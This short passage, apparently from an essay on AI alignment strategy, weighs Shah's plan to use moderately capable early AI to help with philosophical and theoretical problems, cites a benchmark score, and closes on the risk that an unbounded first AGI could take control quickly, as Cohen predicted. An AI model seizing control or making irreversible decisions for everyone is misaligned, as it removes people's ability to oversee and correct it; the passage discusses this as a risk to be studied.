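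Shah's forecast about methods has held up so far, since today's leading models come from machine learning. He also expected the first powerful systems to be only moderately more capable than people, and suggested using them to help solve the theoretical problems before anyone built much stronger systems. Claude Fable 5's high score on DTBench is encouraging, but Dai is concerned about questions whose answers nobody knows. Shah's plan also needs a period in which AIs can help with philosophy but cannot yet make irreversible decisions for everyone. A bounded first AGI could provide that period, but an unbounded one might not if it took control as quickly as Cohen predicted.
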